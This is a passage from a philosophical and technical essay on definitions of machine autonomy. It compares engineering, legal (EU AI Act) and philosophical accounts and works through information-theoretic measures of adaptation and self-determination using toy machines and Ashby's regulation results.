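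On this definition, a system is autonomous only for a particular goal under particular conditions. A car's cruise control may be autonomous for the goal of holding a steady speed on gentle hills, but not on steep ones. The definition has to include uncertainty because engineers could program every action in advance if they knew exactly what would happen. Antsaklis compares an airport train, which runs on rails with little to disturb it, with a car in a city, which has to cope with pedestrians, bad weather and other drivers.

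He grades autonomy with a simple product:

L = M_G × M_U

Here L is the level of autonomy, M_G measures the number, complexity and importance of the goals, and M_U measures the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties. A cruise control that detects a hill ahead and changes gear early has a larger M_U than an ordinary one. If it also keeps a safe distance from the car in front, it has a larger M_G.

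Antsaklis applies the formula to the car industry's six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. The goal at every level is to drive as well as a person on any normal road, so he sets M_G at 10. He sets M_U at 10 for level 5 and 0.1 for level 0, which gives autonomy scores of 100 and 1. He assigns these values himself, and nobody has measured them.

He also offers a second formula, L = M_G / M_I, where M_I measures the outside help the system needs. People have to change the setting on a simple thermostat whenever they go out or go to bed. A smart thermostat senses whether anyone is at home, so it achieves the same comfort with less help and has a higher level of autonomy.

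To get from one formula to the other, Antsaklis assumes that M_I × M_U = 1. This assumption can fail. For example, a machine that stamps out identical parts in a sealed room, following a fixed program, copes with hardly any uncertainty, so it scores close to zero on the first formula. It also needs hardly any help, so it scores very high on the second. The absence of an operator may therefore show only that a machine has an easy job. The formulas can agree only if M_I counts the help that the machine would need in a more demanding place.

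Antsaklis ranks an adaptive controller above a fixed one because it can cope with larger changes in the system it controls. But adaptation raises the level of autonomy only if it enlarges the total set of uncertainties the controller can handle. The room heater's sign rule let it cope with a reversed valve but made it fail in very cold weather, which it would have handled better without the rule. Whether the rule made the heater more autonomous depends on the weight given to each condition.

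### Sifakis's five functions

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis looks at what an agent has to do in order to manage without people. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, lists five functions:

- Perception interprets what the sensors pick up.
- Reflection builds a model of the surroundings and keeps it up to date. (It has nothing to do with the reflective view.)
- Goal management chooses which goals to pursue in the present situation.
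- Planning works out how to achieve them.
- Self-adaptation adjusts behaviour through learning and reasoning, and can change how the agent manages its goals and makes its plans.

A system becomes more autonomous as it takes over these functions from people. An autonomous agent uses at least one of them, so it doesn't have to be self-adaptive. A chess-playing robot, for example, mainly needs goal management and planning, because it can see the whole board and nothing on it is ambiguous.

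Sifakis does not consider a thermostat autonomous, even though it runs without an attendant. It switches the heating on at one temperature and off at another, and its input needs no interpretation. He therefore requires more than independence from people, but the further requirement need not be adaptation.

His own definition complicates this, because it says an agent achieves its goals without human intervention while "adapting to environment variations". A system with a fixed rule can do that if "adapting" only means responding suitably to changed conditions. A year later, however, *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) required all five functions, with little or no intervention. Self-adaptation, which in both papers can include changing the system's goals, was now necessary, so a chess robot that never changed its methods would no longer qualify. The paper concerns future systems,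 such as a delivery vehicle on a busy factory floor, that would meet conditions nobody could predict during development.

### Autonomy and adaptiveness in the AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats autonomy and adaptation separately. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, for some explicit or implicit objective.

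*Recital 12*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. Adaptiveness refers to self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as necessary and adaptiveness as optional. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

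Much ordinary software could be autonomous in this sense, because the Commission counts a system as having some independence even if a person has to supply every input by hand, provided that nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. The requirement of inference keeps such software outside the definition, since the Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

In the Commission's examples, adaptation has little bearing on whether something counts as an AI system. A spam filter that has learned from labelled emails counts, and would still count if its rule never changed again. A satellite system that predicts network traffic and adjusts its own use of bandwidth may not count, because its adjustments only improve computational performance. A chess program that evaluates positions by preset rules may not count either, although Sifakis would call a chess-playing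 robot autonomous.

The Act's definition determines which products the law can cover, but the Act offers no theory of self-government. The Commission advises providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they plan human oversight.

### A machine that nobody attends

Suppose a machine on a remote farm waters a field. It opens a valve when soil moisture falls below 20 per cent and closes it at 30 per cent. It has followed this rule for ten years, and nobody has visited it. A second machine learns how much water each part of its field needs, but waits for the farmer to approve every watering.

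| Account | Fixed rule, no attendant | Learns, but needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive definition, stronger reading | Not autonomous | Passes the test of adaptation |
| The Etzionis' 2016 definition | Autonomous, if its algorithm is complex enough | Not autonomous when watering |
| Antsaklis | Autonomous for this one goal, to a low degree | Loses autonomy through constant intervention |
| Sifakis | Automated but not autonomous | Partly autonomous |
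| AI Act | Has some autonomy but is not an AI system | An AI system with some autonomy |

Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions, even when both sides are right about how the machines work. A farmer who wants to know whether someone has to stay with a machine will prefer the one with the fixed rule, while a researcher studying how machines improve will be more interested in the one that learns.

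The choice of definition matters when a rule depends on the word "autonomous". The adaptive definition is the wrong test for deciding which machines must have a human supervisor. A law that used it to require a supervisor for every autonomous machine would cover the machine that the farmer already supervises but not the one that runs alone.

Its defenders can reply that a machine with a fixed rule can be independent only while conditions stay as its designer expected. Suppose the moisture sensor deteriorates and starts to read 12 points too high. The valve now opens when the soil is actually at 8 per cent and closes at 18, so the crop dries out. Negative feedback can't correct this, because it regulates the reading and not the soil. A machine that stored the correct reading for saturated soil, 45 per cent, could detect a reading of 57 after heavy rain and subtract 12 from then on. That would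 be a lasting improvement, and nobody would have to travel to the field to correct the error.

This is the best reply because it explains why machines that work alone in changeable places so often learn. In another paper, Etzioni and Etzioni describe driverless cars, which people see as the prime example of an autonomous machine, as "learning machines". The stricter requirement in *Autonomics* also supports the reply. But the reply shows that adaptation helps a machine work independently, not that independence consists in adaptation. The farmer could have fitted a more durable sensor instead. And a machine that rewrites its own rule may need more supervision, since it may no longer behave as it did in testing.

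### Governing oneself by one's own values

Formosa and colleagues place the Etzionis' kind of autonomy at the bottom of a spectrum, with the full autonomy of mature human beings at the top. They count the ability to modify behaviour through experience as part of basic agency, but on their account full autonomy requires much more.

They take two sets of conditions from philosophical theories of personal autonomy. Authenticity conditions require that the values and desires an agent acts on be its own, and not the result of manipulation, oppression or undue outside influence. Competency conditions require that the agent be able to reflect critically on its values and adopt aims as a result. They also require that it see itself as entitled to set its own aims among equals, which involves self-respect and self-trust.

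Formosa and colleagues draw three requirements from these conditions. The agent must be able to generate, change and rank its own goals. Here they cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that autonomy depends on second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for instance, may also want to be free of that craving. Other philosophers have objected that someone who grew up under oppression might sincerely endorse the values it taught them. To meet this objection, a theory has to cover how people acquired their values as well as whether they endorse them.

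The agent must also have a real choice. Joseph Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit who can drink a drop of water now or later. He has two options, but they are so meagre that he can hardly be directing his own life. Finally, the agent must be able to examine and revise the principles that guide its choices.

Getting better at a fixed goal satisfies neither authenticity nor competency. Let V be the share of the field that stays healthy, and suppose the learning machine raises V from 60 to 95 per cent by adjusting its parameters. The machine has changed how it waters, but its success is still measured by V, which came from the farmer. A higher score does not make V the machine's own. The machine also has not exercised any ability to examine V, for instance by assessing whether it should water the field at all when the river is running dry.

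Changing its own goal would not make a system reflectively autonomous either, because reflective autonomy requires a change that the agent makes on reflection and endorses. As bidt reports, the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 calls a system autonomous if it can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention. Di Paolo and Iizuka's simulated agent came close to meeting this definition when its oscillating circuit switched it between catching circles and avoiding them, but the agent had no reason for the switch.

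Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who have undergone strong oppressive socialisation, because training imposes the systems' "values" from outside and the systems cannot critically revise them. The outside origin of the values is a weak reason by itself to deny autonomy. Parents also give children values that they did not choose, and few people think that this alone prevents them from becoming autonomous. Children can later question those values, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that AI systems cannot revise theirs.

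### Reflection as a kind of adaptation

A defender of the adaptive definition can argue that revising a value is a form of adaptation. Suppose a woman who prides herself on frankness finds that it keeps hurting her friends, and becomes more tactful. She has made a lasting change because her old way of responding went badly. She needed a standard to judge that it had gone badly. If she examines that standard too, she needs another, and unless this goes on forever, she must eventually rely on a standard she has not examined, which makes her position look rather like the machine's.

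This is a serious difficulty for any theory that makes autonomy depend on a hierarchy of desires. But people need not reason hierarchically. The woman can test frankness against friendship today, and friendship against fairness next year. She always takes some values for granted, but she can examine any of them at another time. The learning machine never examines V, and the adaptive definition doesn't require it to.

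The defender can also say that a standard meant for adult humans compares machines poorly, since thermostats and self-driving cars may all fail it. Formosa and colleagues partly answer this objection by treating autonomy as a spectrum. However, they place current AI systems near the lower end, even though they accept that these systems process feedback and adjust their behaviour. Adaptation alone would therefore move a machine only a short way up the spectrum.

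### Responsibility and respect

The reflective view sets a high standard partly because people use autonomy to decide whom they can hold responsible. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that takes food from campers. The bear acts purposefully and responds to its surroundings, but nobody thinks it deserves moral blame. It might well learn which campers leave food out, but learning this would not make it any more blameworthy. On what they call the standard view, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and must know what morality requires.

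They make a similar point with toasters. One toaster burns people's hands, and another has a warning light because its designer wanted to prevent burns. Neither is a moral agent. To be one, a toaster would at least have to turn on its light because it had deliberated about its obligation to warn people, and do something comparable in a wide range of new situations. A toaster that learned from earlier burns to turn on its light sooner would be adaptive, but it would not have deliberated.

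Adaptation can still affect how responsible people are for what a machine does. Floridi, for instance, considered Deep Blue's programmers only indirectly responsible for its victory. But a reduction in the designer's responsibility does not by itself make the machine responsible. A person may be less to blame for what a bear does than for what a toaster does, even if the bear is not to blame at all.

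It would be wrong to torture the bear for fun, because it can feel pain, yet many philosophers in the tradition of Kant have held that people owe direct moral duties only to rational agents. Formosa and colleagues suggest that people owe moral duties only to conscious beings, but that a limited form of moral agency may be possible without consciousness. They acknowledge that this suggestion needs a fuller defence. If it is correct, a future machine could deliberate about right and wrong although nobody owed it anything, and even a complete account of its autonomy would not settle how people ought to treat it.

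The reflective view and the adaptive definition conflict over whether an autonomous agent can give up its purpose. A doctor who comes to doubt the value of her work and leaves medicine may be exercising her autonomy. But under the homeostatic clause, any departure from a machine's purpose counts as an error for feedback to correct. A machine that examined its purpose, found it worthless and gave it up would become more autonomous on the reflective view but would violate the adaptive definition.

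The defender's best answer is that people build machines to do particular jobs and have good reason to want capable machines that stick to those jobs. Russell and Norvig wanted a learning agent's performance standard to be fixed for a similar reason. This is a strong argument for building machines that meet the homeostatic clause, but a weaker one for calling them autonomous, because the benefit is that the machine keeps to a purpose someone else may have chosen.

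## Can an adaptive system be told apart from a reactive one?

Adaptation is useless as a test of autonomy if nobody can tell which machines adapt. A reactive system has only a fixed rule g, a system with state adds a state s and a transition rule f, and an adaptive system also revises a parameter p. The same machine can usually be written in more than one of these forms, which makes it hard to tell whether it adapts.

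### Three difficulties

The parameter of an adaptive system has to follow some rule of its own, say p′ = h(s, x, p). Now put s and p together and call the pair S. The machine then obeys

S′ = F(S, x)

y = G(S, x)

where F and G never change. Every adaptive system is therefore also a system with state and fixed rules, which is why opening Menace's matchboxes seemed to make its learning disappear.

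Engineers sometimes design learning machines whose rule for learning stays fixed. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) describes a controller that has several candidate models and keeps a weight for each one. After each observation, the controller uses the same rule to update the weights. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the model had assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, if there are only two candidates, with equal weights, and they had assigned the observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

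The redescription also works in reverse. For a fixed s, g(s, x) is a reactive rule, so every change of state amounts to a change of rule. A lift that has recorded a call from the third floor follows the rule "stop at three" and then follows a different rule once it has stopped there, but people wouldn't normally call this change learning.

The second difficulty concerns history. Start a machine in state s₀ and give it the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃. Its outputs are

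y₁ = g(s₀, x₁)

y₂ = g(f(s₀, x₁), x₂)

y₃ = g(f(f(s₀, x₁), x₂), x₃)

Because each output depends only on the starting state and the inputs so far, a single fixed function from input histories to outputs describes everything the machine will ever do. Computer scientists often begin from this description. Russell and Norvig's textbook, as quoted in *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025), treats an agent as implementing a function from sequences of percepts to actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function that assigns probabilities to possible actions given each history.

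Under this description, a learning machine has the same function throughout its life, and a large enough table could replace it. If the inputs are single bits, a table covering every history of up to 20 steps needs about two million entries. The description doesn't distinguish adapting from remembering. It does still separate reactive systems from the rest, because a reactive system's function ignores everything except the latest input.

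A machine can also keep its memory outside itself. For example, a device could read a card marked 0 or 1 and check a lamp. If the lamp is off, the device writes the same digit again, and if the lamp is on, it writes the other digit. The device retains nothing between readings, so it is reactive. But the digit on the card depends on how many times the device has found the lamp on, so the device and the card together have state. A reflex vacuum cleaner could do the same by chalking a mark on every square it cleaned and stopping when it reached a marked one.

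If someone moves the card into the casing, the device gains an internal state but works as before. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), a second paper by Abel and others, argues more generally that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that important quantities can change with the choice of boundary.

### Differences in timescale

Engineers usually answer the first difficulty by pointing out that parameters change slowly and states change fast, so over a short enough period p hardly moves and one can treat the rule as fixed. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to programs that learn by trial and error in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*. They stopped the learning at chosen moments, analysed the program as a system with fixed rules, and let it learn between measurements. Adaptation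 is then the improvement from one measurement to the next.

But speed alone is an unreliable guide. The room heater's running total took hours to settle, while its sign flipped within minutes of the valve's reversal. Classifying them by speed would wrongly make the total the parameter and the sign the state. The sign is also no more permanent than the total. It eventually flips back if the installer corrects the valve, just as the total returns to its old value when the cold weather returns.

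The total reflects how much heat the room is losing, while the sign reflects the effect of the machine's own actions, namely what the pump does when the controller calls for heat.

### Interventions

One can test whether a system is reactive by giving it the same input after two different histories. If the outputs differ even once, and the system does not behave at random, it is not reactive. Matching outputs do not prove that it is reactive, however many runs one makes, because its output may depend on an earlier event that the experimenter never tried.

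Another experiment shows that the memory of the device with the card is on the card, whether or not we count the card as part of the machine. The digits continue as before if we replace the device with a new one of the same make, but not if we change the digit on the card.

To find adaptation, the experimenter has to fix a situation, a period and a standard of success, much as Floridi and Sanders fix a level of abstraction. The experimenter then compares the machine's responses before and after some experience.

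Naidoo (2023), in *What does it mean to be an agent?*, gives a reason to distrust such experiments. In a complex adaptive system, every part affects the others, so removing or changing one part disturbs the rest. Naidoo concludes that nobody can divide an effect between internal and external causes. That is a serious objection to any measure of self-determination, which has to establish what share of a machine's behaviour comes from inside. It matters less for the experiments just described, because someone can reverse the valve and watch whether the room recovers without separating internal from external causes.

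### Self-determination in three one-bit machines

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed such a measure. They ask how much a system's present state reveals about its next state to someone who already knows the history of the environment. If one uses only the present input x, the measure is

A = H(s′ | x) − H(s′ | s, x)

H is uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The bar means "given", so H(s′ | x) is the uncertainty that remains about the next state s′ once you know the input x.

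Three hypothetical machines each store one bit, which is random at the start. At every step, each machine receives a random input, 0 or 1 with equal chances.

- The copier stores its input, so s′ = x. Someone who knows the input already knows the next state, and the present state adds nothing. A = 0 − 0 = 0.
- The keeper never changes its bit, so s′ = s. The input does not help to predict the next state, but the present state fixes it. A = 1 − 0 = 1.
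- The flipper keeps its bit when the input is 0 and reverses it when the input is 1. The input alone leaves the next state evenly balanced, while the input and the present state together fix it. A = 1 − 0 = 1.

The keeper ignores its environment and still scores as high as the flipper. It determines its own state the way a rock determines its own position, and it cannot adapt to surroundings it takes no account of. Self-determination and adaptation are therefore different properties, and a machine can score high without even meeting the input clause of the adaptive definition.

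Bertschinger and colleagues recommend the measure for systems that cannot influence their environment. Where a system fully controls its environment, they leave the environment out and use

A* = H(s′) − H(s′ | s)

This gives the keeper 1 bit and the other two machines 0. The flipper drops to 0 because its present bit doesn't help predict the next one unless one also knows the input. A* therefore separates the flipper from the keeper, but no longer from the copier.

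Ingel and colleagues divide the information in A into a part unique to the system's own state and a part, called synergy, that is available only to someone who knows both the state and the environment. The keeper's bit is entirely unique and the flipper's is entirely synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues had warned that synergy is a problem for their approach, because one cannot attribute the result to either the system or the environment alone. The flipper is a very small example of Naidoo's concern.

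The keeper's score also depends on how it was started. If the factory sets every keeper's bit to 0, the next state is always certain and the score falls to 0. Someone who watches a single keeper for a year will also get a score of 0, because its bit never changes. The score of 1 applies to a batch of keepers with random starting bits.

Anil Seth (2010) proposed a related measure for continuous quantities in *Measuring Autonomy and Emergence via Granger Causality*. The measure compares two predictions of a variable, one from the past of its surroundings alone and one that also uses the variable's own past. The more the variable's own past reduces the prediction error, the more autonomous the variable is. In its ordinary linear form, the measure would miss the flipper, since neither the old bit nor the input alone is correlated with the new bit. Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *Embodied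 cognition and circular causality*, cite both Bertschinger's work and Seth's when they define autonomy as a system's degree of self-determination.

### When the flipper has something to learn

With random inputs, the flipper's changes serve no purpose. Suppose instead that its bit selects one of two responses, one of them right, and that the input is 1 whenever the machine has just chosen the wrong one. The flipper then switches responses after a failure and keeps the same one after a success, which is a one-bit version of the heater's sign rule. If the right response never changes, the flipper finds it after at most one mistake.

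A keeper in the same position has an even chance of being wrong forever. Each machine's own bit now determines its input, so A* is the right version of the measure. The keeper scores 1, assuming a random start. The flipper can learn, yet it scores 0, because its next state is certain once it has found the right response. The flipper works the same way inside as before, and its changes count as adaptation only because its input now signals failure.

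Interventions partly repair the measure. Bertschinger and colleagues offer a causal version for cases where the experimenter knows how the system and its environment interact. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) uses a causal version that sets the system to each of its possible states, including those it would not normally reach. If the flipper's bit and input were set at random in this way, it would score 1 again even after settling down, but the keeper would also score 1.

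Albantakis compared the observed and causal versions on small simulated agents that evolved to follow a path marked with symbols indicating where to turn. In the easiest condition, each symbol always meant the same direction. In two harder conditions, the meanings were random in each trial, so an agent had to discover them or manage without knowing them. She ran 50 simulations of evolution for each condition, and 97 of the 150 resulting agents completed every path.

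The observed measure was close to 0 bits in the easy condition and about 1 bit in the harder ones. Albantakis thinks that in the condition with two random symbols, this bit is probably the agent's memory of what the symbols mean. Agents that all succeeded at the same task hardly differed on the observed measure but differed considerably on the causal one. She concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may have very different degrees of autonomy. Computing the causal measure, however, requires the system's full transition table.

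Her agents also illustrate the first difficulty. Their circuits stayed fixed throughout their lives, so judged by its wiring, an agent that remembers what a symbol means has only changed state. But it responds better to that symbol for the rest of the trial, which means it has adapted over that period. Albantakis notes that the measure might not count this memory at all if it included more of the agent's past inputs. For example, a machine that only delays its input by one step scores 1 bit if the measure includes just the present input, and 0 if it also includes the previous one.

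### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This is the same kind of dependence that set the heater's sign apart from its running total. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

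Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the opposite way three times in four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will set off to the left in order to end up on the right. The cheese has not moved. Only the effect of the mouse's choice has changed.

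The experimenter still has to rule out a mouse that turns left on slippery ground regardless of the consequences. Kenton and colleagues therefore also test the mouse when its choice has no effect. If its policy still responds to changes in the ice or the cheese, something other than the consequences must be driving it. They use a similar test to find out what the mouse wants. When its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants cheese stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

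Kenton and colleagues apply the idea to a heater that someone alters so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat carries on as before, so they do not count it as an agent. The heater with the sign rule changes its policy in a way that suits the alteration. The running total also changes, but for the worse.

The sign rule does less well when its actions have no effect. If someone unplugs the pump on a cold day, the sign still flips when the room falls below 15 degrees, because the controller responds to the temperature and cannot separately detect what the pump does. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly, but the proof assumes that an agent always adopts the best policy available. The sign rule fails to do this in very cold weather, so it is a borderline case on their account.

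Whether even an ordinary thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether one includes its design process. Its designers would have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat a program that stops learning after training the same way. Training in a different world would have produced a different program, so the training process adapts, but the finished program generally does not. They stress that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. A machine's close fit to its surroundings may therefore be evidence only that its maker adapted.

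The test also brings back the problem of history, because its answer depends on what the experimenter counts as a trial. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change that lasts through many trials, which the mouse can learn about, from a change in one trial after learning has finished. Someone could treat the mouse's whole life as a single trial and count all its earlier experience as input. Its policy would then be one fixed function of its history, and the mouse would never count as adapting.

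### How far observations influence actions

Abel and colleagues approach the subject from the opposite direction to Bertschinger. They measure how far a system's observations influence its actions, which they call plasticity. The measure builds on directed information, which adds up what the inputs so far reveal about each output, beyond what the earlier outputs have already revealed:

I(x → y) = Σ I(x₁…xᵢ ; yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

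The letter I on the right stands for shared information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If each one-bit machine outputs its new bit at every step, and the inputs are again random, the results are as follows:

| Machine | A (input known) | A* (input left out) | Input to output, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Keeper | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
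| Flipper | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Of the three machines, only the flipper scores 1 on both A and the flow from input to output, so the two measures together separate all three. They still don't identify adaptation, because the machine that delays its input by one step also scores 1 on both. The purely reactive copier scores as high as the flipper on plasticity alone.

Abel and colleagues pair plasticity with empowerment, an agent's ability to influence what it will later observe. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank because it can bring about more outcomes. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. They also prove that more of one can limit the other within the same agent, because both draw on the same total of exchanged information.

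They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its observations influence its actions and its actions influence its observations. An ordinary thermostat would qualify, since the temperature influences what it does and its actions influence the temperature. So would the room, because their framework lets agent and environment swap roles by relabeling actions as observations and observations as actions. This symmetry suits a general theory of how two systems exchange information, but it leaves out any purpose by which one system's changes could count as improvements.

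The measure can also miss a change of rule. Suppose that a machine's first input permanently determines whether it copies or inverts all its later inputs. If the later inputs are random, the later outputs are random under either rule. Knowing the first input then doesn't help predict those outputs, so the measured influence is zero. If the experimenter instead sets one later input to a known 0, the output shows which rule the machine is following, and the influence rises to 1 bit. Because the change is in the relation between input and output, an experimenter can miss it unless they bring back a known situation. Abel and colleagues designed their measure to work for any window of time and with or without a particular environment, which makes this comparison possible.

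### Whether the choice of boundary is arbitrary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that each of four properties essential to agency, including being an individual separate from the environment, depends on a commitment that an observer makes independently. Together these commitments form a reference frame, which the paper calls an arbitrary choice. It also cites a caveat that finding an agent in a causal model depends on which variables the model includes. This applies to Kenton and colleagues' test, which can find the mouse's decision only if the model contains the cheese or something that leads to it.

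*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to a perspective, not to the system, and would no longer be objective. It proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and allowing agency only in the highest class. But the proposal starts from a system that receives external information through a sensory mechanism, so applying it requires knowing where the system ends. For example, the device from earlier reads the old digit as external information if the card is outside its casing, but the same digit is part of its state if the card is inside.

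The objection is stronger against the word "arbitrary" than against the idea of dependence on a frame of reference. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but police can still catch speeding drivers because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Similarly, someone who plans to move the device to another building has a good reason to count the card as part of it only if the card will move too. People with different questions may draw different boundaries, but each can be right or wrong about what happens within theirs.

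### What a tester needs to know about how a machine was made

According to Wong, people can judge whether an artificial system can act by examining its architecture, as a physiologist studies an organ, or by observing its behaviour, as a field biologist studies a new species. People who judge by architecture may exclude a system only because its mechanism is unfamiliar, while those who judge by behaviour attribute agency too readily, even to geometric shapes moving on a screen. Wong argues that both kinds of evidence are necessary. People would stop attributing agency to a system that behaved convincingly if nobody could find a plausible mechanism behind its behaviour.

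Suppose one machine adapts by learning, while another records its inputs and looks up each response in a table of two million entries. If the table contains exactly the responses that the learner would give, no test of behaviour lasting 20 steps can tell the two machines apart. They differ internally, because the learner has a way of finding good responses, while the other machine has a list that somebody had to work out in advance or copy from a machine that could learn.

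Each test therefore separates some cases and needs its own information:

| Test | What it separates | What the tester has to know or choose |
|---|---|---|
| Same input after different histories | Systems with state from reactive ones | Where the system ends |
| Replacing one part at a time | Memory inside from memory outside | Which parts can hold a record |
| Same situation before and after experience | Lasting improvement from passing changes of state | The situation, the period and the purpose |
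| Bertschinger's measure | Self-determined systems from driven ones | The boundary and the starting states, and for the causal version how the system works |
| Changing what actions do | Responses that depend on their results from accidental or fixed ones | What counts as a trial, and whether to include the maker |
| A fault that the maker did not foresee | The machine's own adaptation from its maker's foresight | What the maker foresaw |

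The most useful test for the adaptive definition compares the machine's behavior in the same situation before and after experience, and also changes what its actions do. The copier, the keeper, the delay machine and the ordinary thermostat fail this test, while the homeostat passes. The machine with the table also passes, as long as the table covers every change in the test.

Only a fault the designer did not foresee can distinguish a machine that adapts from one that follows a table of prepared responses, because the table can contain the right response to such a fault only by luck. A machine that learns may also fail, so the test can show that a machine adapts but not that it doesn't. Ashby could run this test with his glass fibre because he had built the homeostat himself and knew what he had not foreseen. Someone who buys a sealed machine doesn't know which faults its designer foresaw.

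## Does homeostatic feedback keep a system on its objective?

An adaptive machine can change in ways that no longer serve its purpose, and the adaptive definition relies on homeostatic feedback to prevent this. The feedback works only if it holds some variable near its set point and holding it there achieves the machine's purpose. A thermostat with a lamp under it can meet the first condition but not the second, because it keeps its reading at 20 degrees while the rest of the room gets cold.

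### How many responses a regulator needs

In 1956 Ashby stated a basic limit on regulation, which he called the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of different possibilities. The room heater can illustrate the law. A pump that adds heat at a constant rate of u degrees per hour brings that room to 10u degrees above the outside temperature. Suppose that the weather takes one of four values and the pump has four settings. The room then settles at these temperatures:

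| Outside temperature | Pump at 2.0 | Pump at 1.5 | Pump at 1.0 | Pump at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 15 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 |

No temperature appears twice in the same column, so a pump stuck on one setting leaves the room at four different temperatures as the weather changes. If the pump has only the settings 2.0 and 1.0, the best that any controller can do is two temperatures, for instance 20, 25, 20 and 25 from the top row to the bottom. With all four settings it can hold the room at 20 throughout. Each setting produces a given room temperature in at most one kind of weather, so two settings can produce it in at most two. In general, when no column contains a repeat,

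number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The law concerns only how many settings are available. A pump with four settings still needs a controller that picks the right one, and the homeostat's many switch settings didn't help when none of them could correct a fault. The law also assumes that the columns have no repeats, so a room insulated well enough that the weather hardly affected it would need fewer settings. A householder who is happy with anything from 20 to 25 degrees also needs only two. Homeostasis usually requires staying within a range, not holding an exact value, which is one reason simple regulators often achieve it.

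### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, ask what a regulator must be like to choose well. They separate a situation into disturbances, the regulator, the rest of the system and the outcomes. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, the disturbances include the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, the regulator is a set of variables in the hunter's brain, and the good outcomes are hits. For their theorem, they measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), which is their uncertainty in bits. A regulator is optimal if no other would make the outcomes more predictable.

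The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator's responses R depend on the system's events S through a mapping

h: S → R

This means that the regulator always gives the same response to the same event. To prove it, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes meets an event with one response and sometimes with another, and that the two responses lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring the response whose outcome is already more common, so it wasn't optimal. Its responses to one event can therefore vary only if they all lead to the same outcome. A designer can then keep one of the responses and drop the others, which leaves a mapping from events to responses.

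This is much less than the title suggests. For the pump, the mapping is a four-line list that gives 2.0 when it is 0 outside, 1.5 when it is 5, and so on. The list doesn't describe how weather changes or how heat escapes. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping". If one response suited every event, a regulator that always did the same thing would also count as a model.

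In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the theorem does not prove the claim in that title. Baez in 2016 and Wentworth in 2021 had already made this point in blog posts.

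The theorem also leaves out whether the outcomes are good. If the pump could also be switched off, a controller could hold the room at 15 degrees in all four kinds of weather, and the entropy of the outcomes would be zero, as it is at 20 degrees.

The same paper's less famous argument against regulation by error matters more for the adaptive definition. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulation "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because an error must occur before anything corrects it. For example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. A regulator that detects the cause of a disturbance can in principle prevent the error completely.

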